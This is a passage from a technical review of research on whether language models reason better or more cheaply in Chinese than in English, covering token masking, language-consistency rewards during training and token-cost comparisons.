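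About two thirds of the probe's interventions on the Gaokao questions favoured English, so blocking English and adding it in selected places both appeared to help on the same test. Perhaps almost any change to the model's default responses would have corrected a few wrong answers. Switching languages at random points, as often as the probe did, would show how much the probe's predictions contribute.

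### Does the mask itself cause errors?

The main objection to the MATH500 result is that blocking tokens in any language may harm a model. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their English questions can't serve as a control because the mask had almost nothing to block on those questions.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) explains how such harm could arise. At each step, the mask distorts the model's probabilities by $-\log \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the total probability the model gave to allowed tokens. The distortion is close to zero if nearly all the probability was on allowed tokens, but large if the model strongly favoured a blocked token. These distortions add up over a response, and the model has to continue from text it was unlikely to write.

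The mask also acts too late, because it blocks an English term only after the model has written the words leading up to it. Suppose a model starts a sentence with phrase A 60% of the time and phrase B 40% of the time. After A it uses an English term in 99% of cases, and after B it stays in Chinese in 90%. Among the sentences that the model would write entirely in Chinese without the mask, fewer than 2% start with A. With the mask, the model still starts with A 60% of the time, and the mask then blocks the English term that would almost always follow. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) makes the general point that masking token by token does not reproduce the model's own distribution over permitted texts. A score under the mask therefore measures both how well the model reasons in Chinese and how well it continues after a word is blocked.

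Some evidence suggests that the harm is usually modest. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that at points where Qwen3-8B might switch to the wrong language in a translation test, a token in the right language was among its top three candidates 99.3% of the time. A mask would therefore rarely have to force a very unlikely word. They also built a filter that blocks a language only where it seems out of place, which greatly reduced unwanted mixing without lowering task performance. But they reject a ban on all foreign words, since ordinary Chinese text contains names like Python and iPhone.

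*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that masking generally improves a final answer when the reasoning before it stays fixed, because it removes invalid answers. The paper finds that masking the reasoning itself helps only if the traces that remain possible meet a certain condition. Blocking English in a mathematical derivation removes valid steps along with any bad ones, so there is no general reason to expect it to help.

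*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a second test of the MATH500 result. The researchers gave three 2025 models knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out who always tells the truth (the knights) and who always lies (the knaves). The mask restricted which writing system the models could use while reasoning, but not in the final answer. The table shows accuracy on the Chinese puzzles, which GPT-4o mini had translated from English.

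| Model | No mask | Chinese characters only | Latin letters only | Both allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 67% | 69% | 55% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70% | 67% | 61% | 70% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 61% | 59% | 52% | 60% |
| Average | 66% | 65% | 56% | 66% |

Blocking Latin letters lowered accuracy by one point on average, though the largest model did slightly better. A ban on English during Chinese reasoning evidently doesn't have to lower accuracy by 5.6 points. Forcing the models to reason in Latin letters lowered accuracy by 10 points. When the puzzles were in English instead and the models could use only Chinese characters, average accuracy fell from 83% to 57%.

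These results don't contradict those on MATH500, because there was less English for the mask to block. On the Chinese MATH500 questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B mixed languages in 21.2% of its responses, compared with 77.4% for QwQ-32B-Preview, and only 0.24% of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's tokens were not Chinese. Knights-and-knaves puzzles also need no technical vocabulary, so a model has little need for English terms such as "polynomial long division".

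The Hindi puzzles give better evidence about masking itself. The mask changed a great deal there, and restricting the models to Latin letters raised average accuracy from 35% to 59%. Masking can evidently do more good than harm when it moves a model into a language it reasons in better. It could still have caused part of the loss on MATH500, where it moved the model toward a language it reasons in less well. To measure how much, an experimenter could block ordinary Chinese words about as often as the model uses English ones, so that it has to find Chinese synonyms.

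### Mixing as a symptom

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) concluded the opposite in *Logic-RL*, that mixing languages "significantly decreases reasoning ability". They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on fewer than 5,000 English knights-and-knaves puzzles, rewarding it for correct answers. During training, Chinese words began to appear in its English reasoning. Responses containing certain of these words generally earned lower rewards than responses without them.

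This is a correlation, and difficulty could explain it. A harder puzzle is more likely to get a wrong answer, and it also takes more reasoning, which gives a stray Chinese word more chances to appear. Xie and colleagues found that responses containing the English word "recheck" scored lower too, and they suggest that the model uses it when it is unsure. A Chinese word could also be a sign that the model is unsure. They studied Chinese words in English reasoning, the reverse of the usual case in QwQ-32B-Preview, and they leave open whether switching languages could help.

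Other correlations between language mixing and accuracy vary in direction. Li and colleagues trained a small model with reinforcement learning on English problems and report that its mixed responses consistently scored higher than its unmixed ones. Their figures show this at the first four checkpoints where both kinds occurred, but at the fifth the unmixed responses scored higher, 0.611 to 0.555. Their percentages are consistent with 64 responses per checkpoint, which would mean only nine were unmixed at the fifth. In *x1* (2026), whose model can choose its thinking language, responses with more mixing did slightly better on two mathematics tests.

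*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used much more data and adjusted for differences between models, languages and questions. In its first collection, from 17 models and 23 languages, there was no significant link between accuracy and how often a model switched languages. In a larger set of more than 80,000 traces, frequent switching was associated with wrong answers, while using the right words when switching was associated with correct answers. The latter association may simply mean that a model that understands a problem also uses its terms correctly in any language.

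### Counting any correct attempt

Answering the same question once in each of several languages may also help a model. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, using 17 languages, including Chinese, on GPQA and MGSM. They counted a question as solved if at least one of $k$ answers was correct, a measure they call Acc@k. On GPQA, the score rose from about 45% with a single answer to about 90% with one answer in each language. Asking 17 times in English also raised the score, but by nearly 10 points less.

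A user can't obtain this accuracy, because someone has to know which of the 17 answers is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{Acc@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing has $p = 0.25$. It would reach an Acc@k of 68% with four attempts and 99% with 17. Acc@k goes up whenever answers become more varied, even if they don't become more accurate.

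In practice, one could take the most common answer. The table compares GPQA results from four attempts in English with those from one attempt in each of four languages, averaged over the possible choices of languages.

| Model | Any correct, English | Any correct, four languages | Vote, English | Vote, four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 65.9% | 70.0% | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (2024) | 66.4% | 70.2% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
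| R1-Distill-Llama-70B (2025) | 74.3% | 75.5% | 62.9% | 60.0% |

Using four languages raised the upper bound for all three models and lowered the accuracy of the vote. With four English attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's upper bound was below the random guesser's, although its vote was right more than half the time.

Gao and colleagues found that the extra correct answers often came from only a few languages, so majority voting discarded them. Having a model judge the answers was usually even less accurate, because the model tended to favour answers in widely used languages whether or not they were correct.

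## Training a model to keep to one language

Instructions and masks work on a finished model, while training can change which language the model tends to reason in. Training can also cause language mixing, as DeepSeek found with R1-Zero, the forerunner of its January 2025 model, DeepSeek-R1.

### What a reward for correct answers leaves open

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem several times, a program scored each attempt, and the training made high-scoring attempts more likely. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its working between two markers. Nothing else about the working affected the score. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

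Suppose the model solves the pen problem once entirely in Chinese and once with half the working in English. Both attempts give the answer 8 and get the same reward, so training does not favour the one that a Chinese pupil could read. If English words appear more often in successful attempts, for whatever reason, training makes them more common. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace, probably because its earlier training data were mostly in those two languages.

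Its replies didn't help the reader either, since they gave only the final answer. Anyone who wanted an explanation had to read the trace.

### The language consistency reward

For R1, Guo and colleagues first trained the model on a few thousand worked solutions. R1-Zero had written the originals, and DeepSeek's staff and another model rewrote them in a conversational style and in the language of the question. In the reinforcement learning that followed, they added a language consistency reward:

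$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the reasoning trace}}$$

A trace of 200 words, 180 of them Chinese, receives a language reward of 180/200 = 0.9. This is added to the other rewards, so a correct answer with that trace receives 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, not counting the reward for layout.

The training algorithm then compares attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is positive for attempts that the training should make more likely. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per problem, but four invented ones are enough to show the effect:

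| Attempt | Accuracy reward | Language reward | Total | Advantage, accuracy only | Advantage, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all Chinese | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.00 | +1.34 |
| Correct, half Chinese | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.00 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, all Chinese | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.00 | −0.45 |
| Wrong, half Chinese | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −1.34 |

With these weights, switching entirely to English can never raise the expected reward, because it loses a full point and accuracy can add at most one. But using English for 4% of the words loses only 0.04, so it raises the expected reward if those words increase the chance of a correct answer by more than four percentage points. This may be one reason R1 still uses an occasional English word in its Chinese reasoning.

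The formula only counts words, so it does nothing for the other two kinds of clarity, natural wording and a followable order of steps.

### What DeepSeek's ablation found

Guo and colleagues ran an ablation, training a model with and without the language reward to see what the reward contributed. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that had learned from worked solutions produced for R1. Its language consistency declined steadily during reinforcement learning without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were comparable in the two runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

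The experiment found only a slight loss of accuracy, in coding, and didn't test R1 itself. People often retell this as a large loss in R1. The paper's main text may have contributed to the misreading, since it mentions "a slight degradation in the model's performance" without naming the model or saying that the loss was in coding.

R1's scores did fall sharply at one point in its development, but this was before the language reward came in:

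| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% |
| After training on the rewritten solutions | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the fall to the small number of rewritten solutions. Putting each solution into a single language could also have contributed, but the rewriting changed the style too, so the two effects can't be separated using these scores. Both scores then rose by about 15 points during the stage that introduced the language reward. Only an otherwise identical version of R1 trained without that reward could show whether they would have risen further. The final model's 9-point drop on CNMO means little, because the test has only 18 problems and 9 points is fewer than two of them.

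### M-Thinker: a stricter reward

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, used a language reward that accuracy can't outweigh. They trained two distilled DeepSeek models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, and called the trained models M-Thinker. An attempt scores −1 if a detector finds any language other than the question's in the trace or the reply, and 0 if the language is right but the answer is wrong. A correct answer in the right language scores between 1 and 2, depending on how many intermediate results from one of the model's own English solutions also appear in the trace, as judged by a larger model.

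They tested the models on the 374 mathematics problems that Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) translated into ten languages for *MMATH*. The table shows each reward's effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Consistency is the share of responses in which the detector found only the question's language in both the trace and the reply. Accuracy counts correct answers in any language.

| Rewards besides accuracy and layout | Chinese: consistency | Chinese: accuracy | Training languages: consistency | Training languages: accuracy |
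|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 48.5% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Comparison with English | 78.2% | 47.5% | 0.0% | 50.2% |
| Language | 90.8% | 45.0% | 99.2% | 31.7% |
| Both | 91.9% | 49.2% | 99.2% | 35.6% |

When Zhang and colleagues removed only the language reward, 78.2% of the model's responses to Chinese questions were still entirely in Chinese. They write that without this reward the model answered every question in English, which fits their results for the five training languages but not for Chinese.

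The effect on accuracy differs just as much. In the training languages, the language reward lowered accuracy by 18.3 points without the English comparison and by 14.6 points with it. In Chinese, accuracy fell by 3.4 points without the comparison and rose by 1.6 points with it. Neither change in Chinese is distinguishable from chance, because MMATH gives each source contest equal weight. As a result, 63 competition problems account for at least two thirds of the score, and the standard error of one score could be as large as 5 points.

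The 7-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern. With only the accuracy and layout rewards, it solved 63.6% of the Chinese problems and kept to Chinese in 85.9% of responses. With the two extra rewards added and the same training problems, it solved 64.0% and kept to Chinese in 89.2%. Its accuracy in the training languages was 65.9% without the two extra rewards and 57.2% with them.

Chinese probably didn't show the loss because the models were already good at reasoning in it and mostly did so anyway. The language reward therefore had few responses to change, which also makes this a mild test. Since Chinese wasn't a training language, these results show how the training carried over to it, not what a strict reward applied to Chinese problems would do.

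Zhang and colleagues also tried a weaker reward, which worked less reliably. It gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language, so switching out of the question's language raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than about 11 percentage points (0.1 / 0.9). The smaller model switched away from all five training languages, while the larger one kept mainly to four of them and switched away from Korean. Korean was also the language in which M-Thinker's accuracy fell furthest, by 13 points, below that of the model without the two extra rewards.

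### Reasoning in English and answering in Chinese

A developer who cares only about the language of the reply can leave the reasoning in English. Luo and colleagues tested this by training three versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 2024 chat model, on 3,000 worked solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written in English. The first version learned from the English originals. For the other two, GPT-4o mini translated the solutions, giving 300 examples in each of ten languages. The second version learned to reason and answer in the question's language, and the third learned to reason in English but answer in the question's language.

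| Training examples | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy, ten languages | Traces in question's language | Replies in question's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4% | 29.4% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Everything in English | 65.1% | 62.4% | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| Everything in the question's language | 59.8% | 61.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| English reasoning, reply in the question's language | 66.3% | 66.7% | 10.0% | 97.6% |

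The language shares are averages over the ten languages. The 10.0% is consistent with a model that always reasons in English, because English is one of the ten.

On Chinese questions, the version that reasoned in English scored 6.5 points higher than the one that reasoned in the question's language. Translation errors may account for part of this gap, because GPT-4o mini translated long derivations paragraph by paragraph and the model learned from any mistakes it made. The gap is also not much larger than the likely error of a single MMATH score. For a user who wants only a Chinese answer, English reasoning still looks like a sensible choice.

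### polyGRPO: many languages in training, English at the end

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, tried to improve accuracy by varying the language. In their method, polyGRPO, the model answers each training problem five times. Four attempts follow an instruction to use a randomly chosen language, and the fifth may use any language. The rewards depend only on correctness and layout.

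When no language was required, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024) responded in English 47% of the time and in Chinese 42% of the time during the first pass through the training problems. By the second pass, English had reached 83%, and it kept rising. The shift toward English was not always steady. On Bengali questions, the original model used English 90% of the time, but after one pass it used Chinese 68% of the time, and after three passes it used English almost exclusively. The model also became less likely to follow instructions to use a particular language, which is unsurprising because training did not reward it for following them.

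Accuracy on Chinese questions improved on all four tests. The comparison model trained on the same multilingual problems but wrote only English responses:

| Test | Before training | English responses only | polyGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 80.0% | 82.4% | 84.8% |
| MATH500 | 61.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| PolyMath, medium | 20.0% | 23.2% | 31.2% |
| X-CSQA (common sense) | 60.6% | 59.8% | 64.4% |

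Practice in several languages may therefore help a model on Chinese questions even if it ends up reasoning in English. The largest advantage over English-only training, 8 points on PolyMath, amounts to ten problems. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated only whether answers were correct, and that keeping the reasoning in the user's language remains a separate problem. polyGRPO raises accuracy but makes Chinese reasoning rarer.

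### Mixing the training data

Another approach is to teach reasoning in many languages from the start. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, published in September 2026. They began with Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, and trained it on example texts without any reinforcement learning. The examples came from three sources, mixed together in every batch:

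- Worked solutions in English, over 1.7 million of them, taught most of the problem-solving.
- Translated solutions in 44 other languages, including Chinese, showed the model how to reason in the language of the question. Most of these languages had fewer than 5,000 examples.
- About 4.9 million ordinary questions and answers in 67 languages, with no reasoning, kept up the model's general command of those languages.

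Before translating, they removed problems that translation tends to spoil, such as those that ask for an exact number of words.

The trained model reasoned in the language of the question more than 93% of the time, measured over 60 languages and six tests. Mofakhami and colleagues report minimal loss of performance. Adding languages didn't lower accuracy in the languages already covered, and it made the model more consistent in languages for which it had seen no worked solutions. The ordinary questions and answers improved both accuracy and consistency in those unseen languages. English solutions were still needed, especially for hard mathematics. Training on all the sources together balanced accuracy and consistency better than training on one after another.

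These results combine many languages, so the result for Chinese could be better or worse than the overall figure. Two larger models, Command A+ and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were among the strongest in the comparison but also fell short of perfect consistency when the prompt asked them to reason in the language it was written in.

### A model that always reasons in Japanese

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (July 2026) describes how Yuu Jinnai trained a model to reason in Japanese. Jinnai started with Swallow, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training on Japanese text, trained it on translated worked solutions, and then used reinforcement learning with a reward for Japanese reasoning. The finished model, CAT-Thinking, wrote Japanese in every trace on all eight question sets examined, including five in English. A trace counted as Japanese if it contained at least one character of hiragana,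 a script used in Japanese but not in Chinese, though Jinnai's sample traces are entirely in Japanese.

The extra Japanese training mattered a great deal. Swallow learned to reason in Japanese within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. When Jinnai gave the original Qwen3-8B the same preparation and reward, only 6 of 192 traces contained Japanese after 4,000 steps, and the count was the same after 15,000. A reward can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs sometimes, and this model hardly ever reasoned in Japanese.

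CAT-Thinking was competitive with the English-reasoning models on most English tests of mathematics, science and coding, but it did worse on the Japanese versions of GPQA and PolyMath. The comparison may favor CAT-Thinking because every model had to finish within 4,096 tokens. CAT-Thinking had trained under that limit and wrote short traces, while a model that normally writes longer ones could reach the limit before finishing.

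Reasoning in Japanese didn't help CAT-Thinking on tests of Japanese culture. It scored 86.7% on a test of everyday moral judgements in Japan, compared with 88.3% for Swallow, and 85.8% on a test of cultural bias, compared with 97.9%. It also did worse on moral questions translated from English, so Jinnai suspects that training mostly on mathematics, coding and logic caused a general decline.

The training also led CAT-Thinking to open 84.8% of the traces examined with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. The question is in good Japanese but doesn't help the reader. Jinnai attributes it to an early reward that required at least ten tokens of reasoning, which the question easily supplied.

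Models such as Qwen and DeepSeek probably don't need extra pretraining to reason in Chinese, because they already do so on most Chinese questions. A model that has seen little Chinese might need it. The other two problems don't depend on the language, so rewarding Chinese reasoning could just as easily produce empty opening sentences, and training on mathematics and coding could weaken a model's judgement on Chinese social questions. The accuracy results apply least to Chinese, because they reflect how much this particular model had practised reasoning in Japanese.

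### Is the loss inherent?

M-Thinker's second round of training considerably reduced the loss in accuracy. In the five training languages, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 35.6% to 42.7% and the larger model's from 57.2% to 61.8%, while both kept to the right language more than 99% of the time. If the loss came from the language itself, further training in that language should have done little to reduce it.

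The gap between English and Chinese also narrowed. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.2 points higher on MMATH's English questions than on its Chinese ones. After both rounds, the gap was 3.9 points, although the training included no questions in either language. The language reward contributed little to this change, since training without the two extra rewards had already narrowed the gap to 5.6 points. Most of the narrowing seems to have come from more practice at mathematics.

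The main evidence on the other side is the *MMATH* experiment, in which reasoning in the question's language lowered accuracy by 6.5 points in Chinese and 15.0 in Korean, but by less than one point in French and Portuguese. Reasoning outside English evidently need not lower accuracy much. The larger losses in Chinese and Korean could mean that the model had less training in those languages, or that solutions are harder to translate into languages so different from English.

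The loss in Chinese therefore seems to be mainly due to training. A small inherent loss is still possible, because none of these experiments gave a model as much practice at reasoning in Chinese as in English. A developer could test for an inherent loss by training one copy of a model on reasoning in English and another on an equal amount in Chinese, with the Chinese solutions written in Chinese from the start.

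## Whether reasoning in Chinese is shorter

Some users might accept slightly lower accuracy if Chinese made a model cheaper to run. Providers usually charge by the token, and a popular claim is that Chinese prompts need up to 40% fewer tokens than English ones. In *Mythbuster*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the claim in a YouTube video that has more than 2.6 million views and cites no research. A similar claim, that reasoning in Chinese takes fewer tokens, matters more for reasoning models because most of their output is reasoning.

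### Characters, tokens and steps

The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary of common pieces. A word like 语言 ("language") may take one token if the vocabulary includes many Chinese words, but a single character may take two or three if it includes few.

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives token counts for a short greeting in which the model introduces itself:

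| Measure | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, including spaces and punctuation | 82 | 34 |
| Tokens, GPT-4o's tokenizer | 24 | 24 |
| Tokens, OpenAI's previous tokenizer | 27 | 34 |

The Chinese greeting has 59% fewer characters, but it saves no tokens with the newer tokenizer and takes 26% more with the older one. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* reports that Chinese outputs had about a quarter as many characters, but character counts are a poor guide to how many tokens those outputs used.

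For longer texts, too, whether Chinese takes fewer tokens than English depends on the tokenizer. Ren and colleagues compared English and Chinese versions of 23 software bug reports. The Chinese versions took 8% fewer tokens with a tokenizer from the Chinese GLM family, but 2.5% more with Qwen2's, 6% more with Mistral's and 15% more with an older OpenAI tokenizer. Bug reports contain code that stays the same in both languages, so the differences may be larger for ordinary prose.

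A reasoning trace can also be short because it has fewer steps. A model that skips a check saves tokens in any language but may miss a mistake.

### Fewer tokens in mathematics

In *EfficientXLang*, Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025) gave three models released in 2025 mathematics problems in English. They told the models to reason in English or one of seven other languages, but always to give the final answer in English. Each model attempted every problem 16 times. Reasoning in Chinese took 21.1% fewer tokens than reasoning in English for DeepSeek-R1, 21.4% fewer for QwQ-32B and 27.7% fewer for Qwen3-235B-A22B.

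QwQ-32B's saving may not be real. The model reasoned in Chinese in only 79.6% of its attempts. Its largest apparent savings, of about 90%, were in Spanish and Korean, but when asked to reason in those languages it did so in only 6% of attempts. This suggests that some attempts in the wrong language were counted as having few or no tokens. If the fifth of attempts that weren't in Chinese were counted as empty, that alone would produce an apparent saving of about 20%. The other two models reasoned in Chinese almost every time, so their savings don't have this problem.

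Ahuja and colleagues conclude that reasoning in other languages preserves accuracy, but their main measure is lenient. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts is both correct and in the requested language. On AIME 2025, R1 solved 81% of the problems this way in English and about 77% in Chinese. The accuracy of a single attempt fell much further, from 66% to 55%. The table gives R1's single-attempt accuracy on all four tests:

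| Test | Tokens in English | Saving in Chinese | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1,404 | 18% | 75% | 75% |
| AMC 2023 | 3,571 | 14% | 97% | 96% |
| AIME 2024 | 5,637 | 27% | 78% | 70% |
| AIME 2025 | 7,979 | 20% | 66% | 55% |

R1 kept its accuracy on the two easier tests and lost 8 to 11 points on the harder AIME sets. Each set has only 30 problems, so these losses amount to two or three problems. R1's MATH500 score is surprisingly low, given that the older QwQ-32B-Preview scored 92.6% on the same English problems in the experiment on blocking English. The grading program may have rejected some correct answers, which could hide a small difference between the languages.

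### Why the traces were shorter

R1's Chinese reasoning traces were shorter than its English ones even after being translated into English, which suggests that the writing system isn't the only reason Chinese saves tokens. Ahuja and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the Chinese traces, then compared the translations with R1's own English traces on problems that R1 had solved in both languages. They report the comparison only as a chart, without exact figures.

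R1 therefore seems to have written less content in Chinese, as well as fewer tokens. Some of the difference could come from GPT-4o, which may condense long, repetitive traces as it translates them. Translating R1's English traces into Chinese and back would show how much of the difference comes from translation.

A shorter trace can leave out checks, as one problem solved by Qwen3 shows. Asked to simplify √242, the model factored 242 into 2 × 121 in both languages and reached 11√2. In English it then squared the result to check it, checked the factors again and tried dividing by 11 first, but in Chinese it did none of this. The extra checks weren't needed on such an easy problem, but they might catch a mistake on an AIME problem. That could explain why R1 lost accuracy only on the harder tests, though a single example is weak evidence.

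Ahuja and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to choose the better of two correct traces, one in English and one translated into English from Chinese. For R1, it preferred the Chinese trace in 16 of 17 cases on AIME 2025, but in only 55.7% of cases on MATH500, which was not significantly more than half. They had instructed GPT-4o to favour concise reasoning, so it may have chosen traces for their brevity. It also saw only translations of the Chinese traces, so its choices don't measure how clear the original wording was.

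### Cost per solved coding task

In April 2026, Ren and colleagues tested the popular claim on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from Python projects. A bilingual software engineer translated the 50 reports into Chinese. Three models then worked as coding agents, reading files and writing a fix for each bug. A task counted as solved if the fix passed the project's tests.

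The reported result is that Chinese prompts cost MiniMax-2.7 1.28 times as many tokens per task as English ones, GPT-5.4-mini 1.09 times and GLM-5 0.98 times. These ratios don't measure the effect of language. They exactly match the ratios of the number of runs counted in each language, after Ren and colleagues had excluded runs that failed to produce a usable fix:

| Model | Solved in English | Solved in Chinese | Reported token ratio | English runs ÷ Chinese runs |
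|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-2.7 | 33 of 50 (66.0%) | 24 of 39 (61.5%) | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18 of 50 (36.0%) | 12 of 46 (26.1%) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| GLM-5 | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 27 of 49 (55.1%) | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Ren and colleagues report that MiniMax-2.7 used an average of 298,720 prompt tokens per task over 50 English runs and 382,974 over 39 Chinese runs. Multiplying each average by its number of runs gives about 14.9 million tokens for both languages. The two totals also match for each of the other two models. Ren and colleagues seem to have divided one total by two different numbers of runs, so the study can't show whether Chinese used more tokens or fewer.

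The solution rates don't depend on the token counts. All three models did worse in Chinese, but each gap is about one standard error or less, treating the runs in the two languages as independent samples. The excluded runs also matter, because a user who gets an empty fix still has an unsolved task. If every missing run counts as a failure, MiniMax-2.7 solved 66% of the 50 tasks in English and 48% in Chinese. But some of those runs failed because of connection errors, which may have had nothing to do with language.

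Ren and colleagues argue that users should compare the cost of a solved task, and this argument holds despite the problem with the token counts:

$$\text{cost per solved task} = \frac{\text{average cost per attempt}}{\text{share of tasks solved}}$$

Cost per solved task is a fairer measure because it includes the cost of failed attempts. If GPT-5.4-mini solves 36.0% of tasks in English and 26.1% in Chinese, a Chinese attempt has to be about 28% cheaper to break even. The figure is about 15% for GLM-5 and 7% for MiniMax-2.7. The best result in the tokenizer test, an 8% saving, would not be enough for GPT-5.4-mini or GLM-5.

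On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, R1 used 20% fewer tokens per attempt in Chinese, but only about 5% fewer per correct answer. On MATH500, the saving was 18% by both measures because accuracy did not fall.

### Reasoning in classical Chinese

Wenyan, or classical Chinese, is the literary language of premodern China, and it is much terser than modern Chinese. Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small 2025 reasoning model, to reason in wenyan. They took 10,000 questions with worked solutions in modern Chinese and had a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, rewrite the reasoning in wenyan, leaving the final answers unchanged. This cut the reasoning's average length from 1,458 characters to 421. They then trained the small model on the rewritten solutions.

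A model trained this way might improve simply because its reasoning is shorter. To check, Li and Zhou trained a second copy on the same solutions rewritten in compact modern Chinese, and a third on long modern Chinese solutions. They tested all the versions on 588 Chinese multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects and limited the number of tokens in each response.

| Version | Accuracy, limit of 1,024 tokens | Accuracy, limit of 6,144 tokens | Average tokens used, limit of 6,144 |
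|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4% | 58.8% | 3,390 |
| Long modern Chinese | 37.1% | 53.7% | – |
| Compact modern Chinese | 52.2% | 53.4% | 274 |
| Wenyan | 52.9% | 55.6% | 468 |

With the 1,024-token limit, the wenyan (classical Chinese) version scored 41.5 points higher than the original model, and the compact modern version, which used no classical Chinese, scored 40.8 points higher. The original model did badly mainly because it ran out of tokens before answering 87.5% of the questions. A related model that answered without any reasoning scored 41.5%.

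Training on the long solutions raised accuracy by 25.7 points, so brevity doesn't explain the whole gain. Making the solutions compact added another 15.1 points, and using wenyan instead of compact modern Chinese added 0.7, or about four questions. Even the long solutions may have helped partly by teaching the model to write less than it normally did.

At higher token limits, the wenyan version scored a little over two points higher than the compact one, and it was also slightly ahead on two other Chinese tests. The models wrote without randomness, so a response that finished within 1,024 tokens would be the same at every higher limit, which means the results at different limits are not independent evidence. The wenyan version also used 55% more tokens than the compact version at the lowest limit and 71% more at the highest, so its small advantage could come from longer working rather than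 from classical Chinese.

How the larger model rewrote the solutions mattered more than whether it used wenyan or modern Chinese. With the 1,024-token limit, versions trained on wenyan scored between 47.4% and 53.7%, depending on the rewriting model and prompt. The version trained on the most compressed wenyan scored 49.3%, lower than the version trained on compact modern Chinese.

With 6,144 tokens available, the original model was the most accurate, even though it gave no answer to 14.3% of the questions. In mathematics it scored 83.8%, compared with 72.1% for wenyan and 70.6% for compact modern Chinese. It used about 5,800 tokens per correct answer, compared with 840 for wenyan and 510 for compact modern Chinese. Short reasoning suits someone with many easy questions and a small budget, but not someone who needs correct answers to the hardest questions.

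### Where a saving can come from

The tokenizer alone probably can't explain Qwen3's 27.7% token saving in mathematics, because Chinese took slightly more tokens than English with an earlier Qwen tokenizer in the test on bug reports. Qwen3 more likely saved tokens by leaving out words and steps, which also fits the translation check on R1.

A Chinese prompt doesn't necessarily produce this saving, because the model may still reason in English. Even when it reasons in Chinese, the saving is small relative to all the tokens used in a coding task. An agent repeatedly rereads code and its own earlier steps, so the bug report is a small part of its input. The models' output, including their reasoning, made up only 3% to 17% of the tokens in the coding study, so reducing it by a fifth would reduce the total by less than 4%. The percentage saved in money would be larger, because output tokens usually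 cost four to five times as much as input tokens.

Results for newer models also vary. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude models 25 school questions in 43 languages, without specifying a reasoning language. Claude's outputs were longer in languages where the question took more tokens, with a correlation of 0.95 between input and output length, compared with only 0.33 for GPT-5.1. An inefficient tokenizer may therefore raise the cost of a Claude response by lengthening both the question and the output. Claude also sometimes reasoned in Russian about questions in Kazakh, so the question language did not always determine the reasoning language.

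If the saving comes mostly from leaving content out, a model might achieve it in English too. Asking for brevity may not be enough. When Li and Zhou prompted their original model to reason concisely, its accuracy rose by only two points at the lowest limit and fell by 11 at the highest. Training worked much better at low limits, and it could also use English solutions. Ahuja and colleagues compared Chinese reasoning only with ordinary English reasoning. Comparing it with equally short English reasoning would show whether Chinese itself has any advantage.

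## Following other instructions when the language is Chinese

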